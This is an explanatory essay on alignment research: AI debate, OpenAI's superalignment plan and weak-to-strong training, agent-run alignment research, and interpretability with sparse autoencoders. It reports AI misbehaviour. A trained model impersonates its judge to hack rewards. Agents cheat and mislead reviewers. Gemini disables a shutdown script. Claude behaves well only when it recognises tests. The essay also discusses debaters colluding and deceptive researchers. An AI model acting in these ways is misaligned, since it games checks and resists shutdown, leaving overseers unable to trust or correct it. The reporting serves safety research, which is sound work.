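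Irving and colleagues worried in 2018 that people might believe what they already wanted to. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 participants across five experiments. The topics were ten little-known developments in science and technology, and about half of the participants began with a false belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argued for opposite claims in three short turns each.

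Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy made no significant difference (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after). A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. So debate can move people away from a false belief, even when they could have looked at the same evidence as the debaters. But there were only two options, so a single judge's 57.6 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and would give a very noisy training signal. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that drop could be due to chance.

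Style also affects verdicts. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's arguments in styles meant to exploit common biases, without changing the story's facts. This moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. They had kept only debates in which the new style swayed at least one model judge, so the figure is weak evidence of how common the problem would be in ordinary debates. But training also selects for arguments that sway the judge, on a much larger scale, because it reinforces whatever wins.

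### Training with debate

Most of these studies used debate to help a judge without training any models, whereas the 2018 proposal was about training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of that proposal so far. RLAIF is a variant of RLHF in which a language model replaces the human rater. Reward hacking means getting high ratings by exploiting the rater's mistakes.

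The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. Without an opponent, the model soon learned to fool the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It began to insert remarks into its solutions that impersonated the judge, and by 30 per cent of the way through training it did so about 90 per cent of the time.

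In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised each solution and earned whatever share of the judge's votes Alice did not. Accuracy on new problems reached 74.7 per cent, compared with a peak of 72.6 without Bob and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded right answers directly. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the flawed judge and a perfect one. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy then stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the gain because people training a model on questions without known answers could not tell when to stop.

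Without a length limit, Bob, the critic, won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers had to limit its criticism to 150 words, which may also prevent it from explaining a subtle mistake. With a weaker judge, Bob invented quotations and claimed errors that weren't there. Wells and colleagues reported the same year that their critic also learned to win with spurious objections, although the solutions it criticised still improved.

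Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest Bob in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a shorter account of the work. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and after training they keep only Alice's first answer. This is reasonable if the aim is better answers, but it gives up the 2018 hope that both sides would do best by telling the truth.

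In a side experiment that bears on the central claim, the researchers used the known answers to reward Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, whether that meant defending Alice's solution or refuting it. He improved only slowly. In a separate run he learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones quite well, so the difficulty was probably in persuading the judge. This suggests that a debater who knows better can easily refute a lie and still fail to convince a weak judge.

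Both teams worked on mathematics problems in research runs. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI companies to use today's models as judges when training the next ones, and see debate as a way to make those judgements more accurate. They next want to try debate on tasks without clear right answers.

### A safety case with gaps

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what such an argument would need if a developer relied on debate. Most of them worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their imagined system does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the work, for instance by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

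1. Training has brought the system close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong or dishonest answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the system is in use, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

To make the last claim plausible, they put the system in an isolated data centre, let it work for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and then reset it. They also exclude questions that call for value judgements. The argument would not cover settings where a single bad action could be catastrophic.

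The first claim is probably the hardest to defend. A system could resist being changed by avoiding certain strong arguments during training, so that training never reinforced them. Nobody knows how to rule this out, though Buhl and colleagues list several ideas, including using the kind of heuristic explanations ARC is looking for. Two debaters could also collude to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides are really trying to win, so they would start with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude.

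The second claim depends on the stability assumption in prover-estimator debate and on people rewarding right answers reliably enough. The experiments with human judges give some reason to doubt that people are this reliable. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could yet make a strong case along these lines, but they expected better techniques to strengthen it considerably.

In 2018 Irving and colleagues asked for experiments with both people and machines to test whether debate works, and that milestone is *reached*. Their final aim was to get honest information far beyond what the judge could work out alone, which is *not reached but still pursued*. Debate has helped some weaker judges by a useful margin, but the gap in ability between debaters and judges has been modest, and the largest gains have come when the debaters could show the judge something it had not seen.

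## What became of OpenAI's 2023 plan to solve superintelligence alignment in four years?

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team that would try to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", where superintelligence means AI systems much smarter than humans. The plan included scalable oversight. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team. The company pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over the same four years.

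OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and said success was not guaranteed. In a footnote, it said that solving the problem included producing evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community, so OpenAI alone could not judge whether it had succeeded.

### An AI system to do the research

According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at about human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. The team did not intend to align a superintelligence directly. With enough computing power, OpenAI could run a great many copies of the AI researcher.

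The team had to do three things before it could trust such a researcher. First, it needed a training method, using scalable oversight, for tasks that people find hard to evaluate. It then had to validate the resulting model by automating the search for bad behaviour and suspicious internals. Finally, it would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods caught them.

The plan was attractive because the first automated researcher needed to be only about as capable as the people checking it, and each generation could then help align the next. But alignment research is hard to evaluate. A deceptive automated researcher could propose a training method with a subtle flaw, and its overseers might well approve it. The plan therefore depended heavily on the validation and the deliberate tests.

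### What happened to the team

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining staff, about 25 people. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, but Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who co-wrote the team's main paper, had also left by that August, according to Fortune (2024).

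Leike also said his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to 20 per cent. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra processors. One source said nobody had told the team how to count the 20 per cent, which might have meant 5 per cent a year or almost nothing until the fourth year. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned after the staff rebelled. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. All the sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

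Five senators later wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would honour the pledge (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would, and described the pledge, in BNN Bloomberg's (2024) words, as 20 per cent for "safety-related research over multiple years". Altman posted that the share was for safety efforts "across the entire company", NDTV reported.

OpenAI is right that the pledge was never to one team alone, because it said in the 2023 announcement that many teams would contribute. But it reserved the computing power for superintelligence alignment, and it listed the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. Counting all safety work towards the 20 per cent makes the promise much easier to keep.

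The original wording was already generous to OpenAI. It fixed the amount of computing power in July 2023, so if the company's total grew tenfold, the pledge would come to only 2 per cent of the new total. OpenAI could also provide most of that computing power in the final year without breaking the pledge.

### Weak teachers and strong students

In December 2023, the team published its main result, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues). They used a small model to stand in for human supervisors and a large one for a superintelligence. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to show the best it could do.

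Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student it trains 72 per cent, and the copy trained on correct answers 80 per cent. The student has gained 12 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.6. It would be 0 if the student had only matched its supervisor.

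A student can outperform its teacher if it already understands the task, because then the labels only have to indicate which task to do. The risk is that it learns to predict the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. This is the human simulator from the ELK report, with a small model in place of the human. Given unlimited data, simple training on the weak labels should produce a student that imitates the teacher this way, with a PGR of zero.

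Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The student outperformed its teacher in nearly every case, but the margin varied by task.

| Task | PGR from simple training | Effect of the best simple improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers; often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and largest student |
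| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers; can exceed 40% when the gap is small | Higher, especially for larger students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 10%; almost never over 20% | About 10 to 20 points higher |

On the language questions, the improvement came from rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's. On the preference task, first training the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without the ratings, helped.

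The last row has the worst results and is the most relevant to alignment, because the reward model in RLHF predicts people's preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

The chess improvement came from a small test of the plan's idea that each generation of models can help align the next. The researchers placed two models of intermediate size between the weakest and the strongest and had each model teach the next one up, rather than having the weakest teach the strongest directly. This made little difference on the language questions and none on the preference task.

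Large students also tended to improve at first and then get worse as they picked up their teacher's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 points on the language questions, but identifying that moment required the correct answers.

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because they learn from human text, whereas these students had no practice at imitating small models. (The larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes.) Second, the students had probably seen people solve similar tasks in their training text, so the knowledge may have been unusually easy to bring out. The researchers offered their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them. PGR also requires correct answers to set the ceiling, so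 nobody could calculate it for a task that only a superhuman system can do.

Later theory partly explains the pattern. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error and traces the main limits to the teacher's quality and the training objective. The student does best when the teacher is fairly good and training doesn't run too long. Neither condition is reassuring when people have to teach tasks beyond their own abilities.

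### Handing the problem to Claude

By 2026, AI agents could work on weak-to-strong training themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people spent seven days tuning four of the most promising earlier methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, sharing their findings in a forum, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

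That is close to a perfect score, but only on one set of chat tasks. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made results worse on coding. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic had tested only one idea in a simple way, so the failure may not mean much, but the method would have to work on production models.

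The agents also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified such entries.

Other researchers used agents to correct bad behaviour in models. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that trains models out of failures such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a larger study published by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in August 2026, covered ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and obeying jailbreaks. Kirchner was formerly on OpenAI's team.

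For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, wrote training methods and tried them on a model with two to seven billion parameters. They had up to 48 hours, and each attempt took about half an hour of training. Three to five benchmarks measured the failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated what share of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method therefore scored zero overall if it failed to improve the score on even a single benchmark.

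The agents reduced all ten failures. Their leading methods also did better than no treatment on unseen benchmarks, and the methods chosen for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and had up to eight hours. These ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. In a summary, Anthropic compares the 85 per cent of the gap that the agents closed on deception with 20 per cent for the researchers, but the 20 per cent is an average of six proposals. Claude's best method did 20 per cent better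 than the best of those six.

Perhaps a fairer comparison is between 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, so an experienced researcher's suggestion seems to add little on problems of this kind.

The methods may have weakened the models' general abilities. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly did so, but their samples could not reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The test therefore could not establish Anthropic's statement that the fixes did not degrade capabilities.

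A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly the agents re-ran the same model to get a higher score by chance, though in eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but the researchers warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Another experiment comes closest to the 2023 plan because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65 per cent on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. Sonnet 5 chose its methods by their scores on that kind of audit, which probably inflated the result. Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than the model it worked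 on, scoring 156 to the other's 158 on a general index of capability.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI kept the idea of an automated researcher after it disbanded the team. The Information reported that in late 2025 Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, predicted AI with the research ability of an intern by September 2026 and a more advanced researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, said the company had reached the first target by its own measurements.

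OpenAI uses "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work researchers hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

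The intern works on AI research in general, most of which makes models more capable. OpenAI says, correctly, that an automated AI researcher can also do alignment research, but it reports no alignment results from the intern.

### Is this what the plan meant?

Neither the August study nor the intern amounts to aligning superintelligence. Chen and colleagues chose failures that benchmarks can measure. They contrast these with problems such as scalable oversight and ELK, where people struggle to tell whether an answer is right. The 2023 plan was about these hard-to-judge problems. Benchmarks also miss problems in current models. Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing did not reveal the misalignment behind its models' cybersecurity incidents in 2026.

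There is a reasonable case for starting with measurable problems. Anthropic suggests that if agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked across many subjects, researchers could use those methods to train agents to judge work that is harder to verify. This is essentially the 2023 plan again, and it needs a method that transfers. The best one so far did not clearly help a production model.

OpenAI's milestone of a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher is *partly reached*, because AI agents now match or beat experienced people's ideas on some well-measured problems. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic rather than OpenAI. The pledge of computing power for superintelligence alignment is *withdrawn or replaced*, since OpenAI now says it covers safety work of every kind.

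OpenAI has not reached the plan's final aim but is still pursuing it, with nine months to go. In September it wrote that "we do not yet know how to safely get all the way" to aligned AI systems that improve themselves. In 2023 it planned to have used an automated researcher to solve the problem by July 2027. Its target for having that researcher is now March 2028, eight months after that deadline.

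## Can interpretability list everything a model represents?

OpenAI's 2023 plan relied partly on an automated search of a model's internals for signs of misalignment. Enumerative safety, Anthropic's hope of listing every feature in a model, would be the most thorough search of this kind. A complete list would in principle require neither a competent judge, as debate does, nor someone to think of the right test, as ordinary testing does.

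### From circuits to a complete list

The idea grew out of *Zoom In* (2020), in which Olah and colleagues studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and found neurons that responded to curves, wheels or dogs' heads. They could also interpret some of the connections between neurons, such as those that made a car neuron respond to wheels in the lower part of its view. They called a group of connected features a circuit and suggested that circuits could become "a kind of epistemic foundation for interpretability", a passage Olah quoted again in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). People can check a claim about a small enough circuit much as they check mathematics, and with enough effort they might break claims about a whole model down into claims about circuits.

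The safety goal came two years later, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Elhage, Hume and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone. They thought "the ability to identify and enumerate over all features" was a promising tool for this. It would let people make claims about everything in the network at once, and might reveal problems nobody had thought to look for.

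Elhage and colleagues noted that a bare list of features would not be enough. Any model that understands people has to represent deception, so finding a deception feature proves little. They suggested a subtler claim, that the deception features take no part in certain circuits. In the 2023 essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that no feature is good or bad in itself, just as you can't tell from its individual atoms whether a molecule is poisonous. The inventory therefore has to cover how features combine, which is a much bigger job than naming them.

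Others stated the ambition just as broadly. The 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* described the aim as completely specifying a network's computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. But Olah had called the safety goal a "north star" with a significant chance of not working, and Elhage and colleagues expected every route to that goal to be very difficult in a modern language model.

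In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared this to a brain scan for AI. This is a weaker goal than a full inventory, since a scan can find most problems without identifying every feature. In the same essay he said he would bet strongly on getting there within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), so 2027 was a target, not his forecast.

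### More features than neurons

Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares interpreting a network to reverse engineering a program without its source code. The line "y = x + 5" is meaningless until someone knows what x and y stand for. A network's activations correspond to the variables, and reading them would be fairly easy if each neuron stood for one thing, but many neurons stand for several. One neuron in an image model responded to cats' heads, paws and the fronts of cars, and in language models such mixtures are the norm.

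The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each one a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in tiny networks. One had to squeeze five feature values into two numbers and then recover them:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx + b)$$

Here x is the list of five values, W compresses it to two numbers, Wᵀ expands it again, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it kept all five as directions spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle.

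If one feature is active with strength 1, the network's reading is 1 for that feature, about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) for each of its neighbours, and negative for the other two. If b subtracts 0.31 from every reading, only the active feature's reading stays positive. But if two features that aren't neighbours are active together, they partly cancel each other, and the feature between them gets the highest reading even though it isn't active.

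Such mistakes matter less when features are rare. If each of the five is active on a tenth of inputs, two or more are active together on about 8 per cent of inputs. If each is active on one input in a thousand, this happens about once in 100,000 inputs. Many features of language are rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues gave themselves as an example, since the model had information about several of them, although their names presumably made up less than a millionth of its training text.

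Large networks also have room for far more features. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, two directions chosen at random typically have a cosine of only about 0.01, so they barely interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues used a result from signal processing to derive an upper limit on the number of features a layer can hold. The limit is proportional to the number of neurons, and it is 500 times higher for features active once in a million inputs than for features active once in a thousand.

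Superposition rules out the obvious ways of listing a model's features. Researchers can't read the features off the neurons. They also can't find one feature, remove its direction and look for the next, because removing it damages every feature that overlaps with it. Olah (2023) said in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, that interpretability's value for safety would depend on solving this problem.

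One remedy is to train networks that have less superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this with a rule that preserves a signal concentrated in one neuron and shrinks a signal spread over many. It leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The share of neurons that a person could quickly explain rose from 35 to 60 per cent. But the rule alone made models perform as if they were 30 to 50 per cent smaller. An extra rescaling step restored the performance, apparently in part by scaling the shrunken signals back up, so the features that were still hidden may have become even harder to find.

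### How a sparse autoencoder works

The other remedy is to leave the network alone and untangle its activations afterwards. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network. It works as follows:

1. Researchers record the activations x of one layer while the model reads a large amount of text.
2. An encoder converts x into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, each either zero or positive.
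3. A decoder gives every feature its own direction wᵢ and rebuilds the activations as x̂, the sum of each direction times its strength, plus a constant.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the loss

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The directions together form the dictionary. The first term of the loss penalises a poor copy of the activations, and the second penalises using many features or strong ones. Without the second term, the autoencoder could copy x well in many meaningless ways. Adding it means that the solution with the lowest loss uses only a few features at a time, and researchers hope these match the ones the model itself uses.

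The penalty also makes the measured feature strengths too low. Suppose a single feature with a direction of length 1 is present with true strength a. The autoencoder minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, it gives a feature of strength 1 a value of 0.9 and misses any feature weaker than 0.1. Later versions avoid this shrinkage by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, such as the top 32, and setting the rest to zero.

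The autoencoder doesn't label its features. To work out what one means, researchers look at the passages that activate it most, or have a language model read them and write a description. They can then test the description by turning the feature up in the model being studied and watching what it does. Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

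### What the dictionaries left out

In October 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used the method on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Activations rebuilt from a dictionary of 4,096 features preserved 79 per cent of what the layer contributed to the model's predictions, and most of the features were much easier to understand than the neurons. It was still unknown whether the method would work on a model that people use.

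Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) addressed that question in *Scaling Monosemanticity* by building three dictionaries for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. Many entries were dead, meaning they never became active on a sample of ten million tokens.

| Dictionary size | Dead entries | Entries left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4 million | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
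| 34 million | about 65% | about 12 million |

The method clearly scaled. Templeton and colleagues found features that responded to the same idea in several languages and in pictures, along with features for deception, flattery and security holes in code. However, the rebuilt activations captured at least 65 per cent of the variation in the originals, so up to 35 per cent of the variation in that one layer was missing. The model could name all the London boroughs when asked, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them.

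The researchers said they had no estimate of how many features there were and did not know how they would tell when they had found them all. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of the full number, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had.

Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in this model, a figure that seems to include the dead entries. He thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the 12 million live entries amount to about 1 per cent of that total.

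OpenAI got a similar result with GPT-4. In June 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million features, of which only 7 per cent were dead. When they replaced one layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. That is a large loss for a single layer, and it means that what the dictionary failed to capture affects GPT-4's predictions.

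There are two reasons to doubt that enlarging dictionaries would eventually make them complete, even though larger ones keep revealing concepts that smaller ones missed. The first is that features tend to split as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, in a small dictionary and three more specialised features in a larger one. Patrick Leask and colleagues showed in 2025 that one could also break a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". It isn't obvious which of these belong on a list of everything the model represents.

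The second reason is that the list depends on chance. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on the same layer of the same model with the same data, changing only the random starting point. About 30 per cent of the features matched. Each dictionary may still contain many features the model does represent, but a list that mostly changes with retraining isn't yet an inventory of the model.

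Olah's "The Next Five Hurdles", in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), lists missing features as one of the problems still to be solved. Another is that a model may spread a feature across several layers, where a dictionary for one layer will not find it.

### Do the features help with anything?

A partial list can still be useful, and by 2025 several groups had begun to compare sparse autoencoders with simpler tools on practical tasks. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of two detectors of harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from training. One was an ordinary probe that could use all of a layer's activations, and the other could use only a few sparse autoencoder features. The team had expected the second to do better on unfamiliar requests, because each of its inputs represented something recognisable and it had less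 opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests, and the sparse one did clearly worse. Training the autoencoder on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier with 113 datasets. They tried scarce data, wrong labels and unfamiliar test cases, where cleaner features should have helped, and found no consistent advantage over simple methods.

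Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites one exception, a study in which sparse features did better at spotting personal information, though not on the English data alone. The team also credits autoencoders with discoveries that nobody was looking for. For example, researchers studying false answers came across features that were active when the model had information about a person or place. Changing these features could make the model invent facts about unfamiliar names, or say "I don't know" to questions it could easily answer.

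These comparisons undermine a common argument for the features, that they show the model's own concepts more cleanly than any direction found by a cruder method. If that were true, a harm detector built from the features should have worked at least as well as the probe. The comparisons are not quite a test of enumerative safety, though, because a probe of this kind finds only what people already know to look for, and the list was meant to catch what they hadn't thought of.

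### Tracing one answer at a time

How dangerous a feature is depends on what the model does with it, so Anthropic also studied how features connect. In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the parts of a language model that are hardest to read. The substitute was made of features that could directly affect later layers. For a single prompt, they then graphed which features had activated which others on the way to the answer, and they included whatever the substitute failed to reproduce as unexplained error.

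When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for Californian ones, the model answered Sacramento. When writing a rhyming couplet, it selected the rhyme word before it began the second line. When it added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, but its explanation described the school method of carrying the one. This last result is a small example of the gap between what a model computes and what it reports, which research on eliciting latent knowledge tries to close.

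Anthropic chose these examples because they worked. The method gave a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even then the graphs covered only part of the computation. The substitute network, run by itself, predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. Analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that people had found, by hand, only a small number of the millions of circuits he expected a model to contain.

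Each graph also explains only one answer, whereas enumerative safety needs claims about every possible input. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains why it is hard to extend the analysis from single prompts to the whole network. Features in superposition overlap, and this overlap creates many links between unrelated features in different layers. For any one prompt, researchers can ignore most of these links because the features involved are inactive. A map of the whole network has to include them all, so researchers must separate them from the meaningful links. Anthropic had studied single prompts mainly to avoid this problem.

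### Google DeepMind changes course

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was no longer trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now wanted to work directly on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and to measure progress with proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for goals concerning future ones. It called this approach "pragmatic" interpretability. The team conceded that the change was giving up in a strictly technical sense, but said its real goal did not require full reverse engineering.

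Part of the explanation was that the team was disappointed with sparse autoencoders, on which it had spent much of 2024. It had measured progress by how well they copied activations with few features, but came to think that this had taught it little, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. The error also showed no sign of going away. Networks often compensate when researchers disable a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Models had also begun to work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, which the existing methods handled badly.

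The rest of the explanation was opportunity. Models now behaved in ways worth investigating, and simple methods often sufficed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether to finish its task first. Once the prompt stated clearly that shutting down took priority, the model always complied. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted.)

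Google DeepMind's researchers took their main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0 per cent for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Lindsey's team used the difference between just two contrasting prompts to compute a steering vector, a direction in the model's activations that represents "this is a test". When they subtracted this vector while the model ran, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better at this, although the Google DeepMind researchers say that in 2024 they would certainly have predicted that autoencoders would make it easier.

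I would not take 8 per cent as the model's true rate of misalignment. The vector might have added some misalignment itself, though Google DeepMind doubts it. Lindsey's team also found other vectors that stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave, so the figure depends on the choice of vector. Still, the original 0 per cent was misleading, and people who could work with the model's internals were able to show this with only a rough idea of what was going on inside.

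### The case for full understanding

In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo objected that nobody can plan a great discovery by working backwards from its uses. He argued that Newton could hardly have predicted the uses of mechanics before inventing it, and would have done worse if he had considered only projects likely to be useful within ten years. The DeepMind team agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, and said its members disagreed about how many. But it thought too many in the field were already doing so, because most researchers enjoy that kind of work.

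Leo Gao defended the original goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He thought people had exaggerated its death and pointed to recent work on language models with nearly all their connections set to zero, so that each neuron affects only a few others. He and his colleagues at OpenAI could isolate small, readable circuits in these models for simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark. This revives the idea of designing networks that are easier to read, but it has the same drawback as in 2022, because the sparser models were less capable for their size. Gao and his colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero connections, while commercial models have billions or more.

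The Google DeepMind team acknowledges that, in its pragmatic approach, a method can succeed on a proxy task and still fail in harder cases. A lie detector might do very well by noticing when a model writes "I should lie now", and then miss a model that plans its lies more carefully. Proxy tasks also need a known answer. The team points out that in the auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, some of the successful searches amounted to finding the suspicious documents in the training data. Success on tasks like these is good evidence only for problems people have already thought of.

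The two sides partly disagree about what the danger is. Probes and steering vectors take little compute and work well enough to be very useful if future models fail in ways that people can anticipate. But if the worst failures are the ones nobody anticipates, researchers still need something like a complete account, which none of the simpler methods offers. ARC agrees that the account should be complete but has dropped the requirement that people can read it.

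In July 2026 Anthropic published a paper on a global workspace of verbalisable representations, which are those a model can put into words. In cognitive science, a global workspace is a small shared store through which a mind's many specialised processes exchange information. Verbalisable representations are a sensible place to look for a model's plans and reasons, and a model should have far fewer of them than it has features. But they leave out whatever the model cannot put into words, so even a full list of them would not be the list that Elhage and colleagues wanted.

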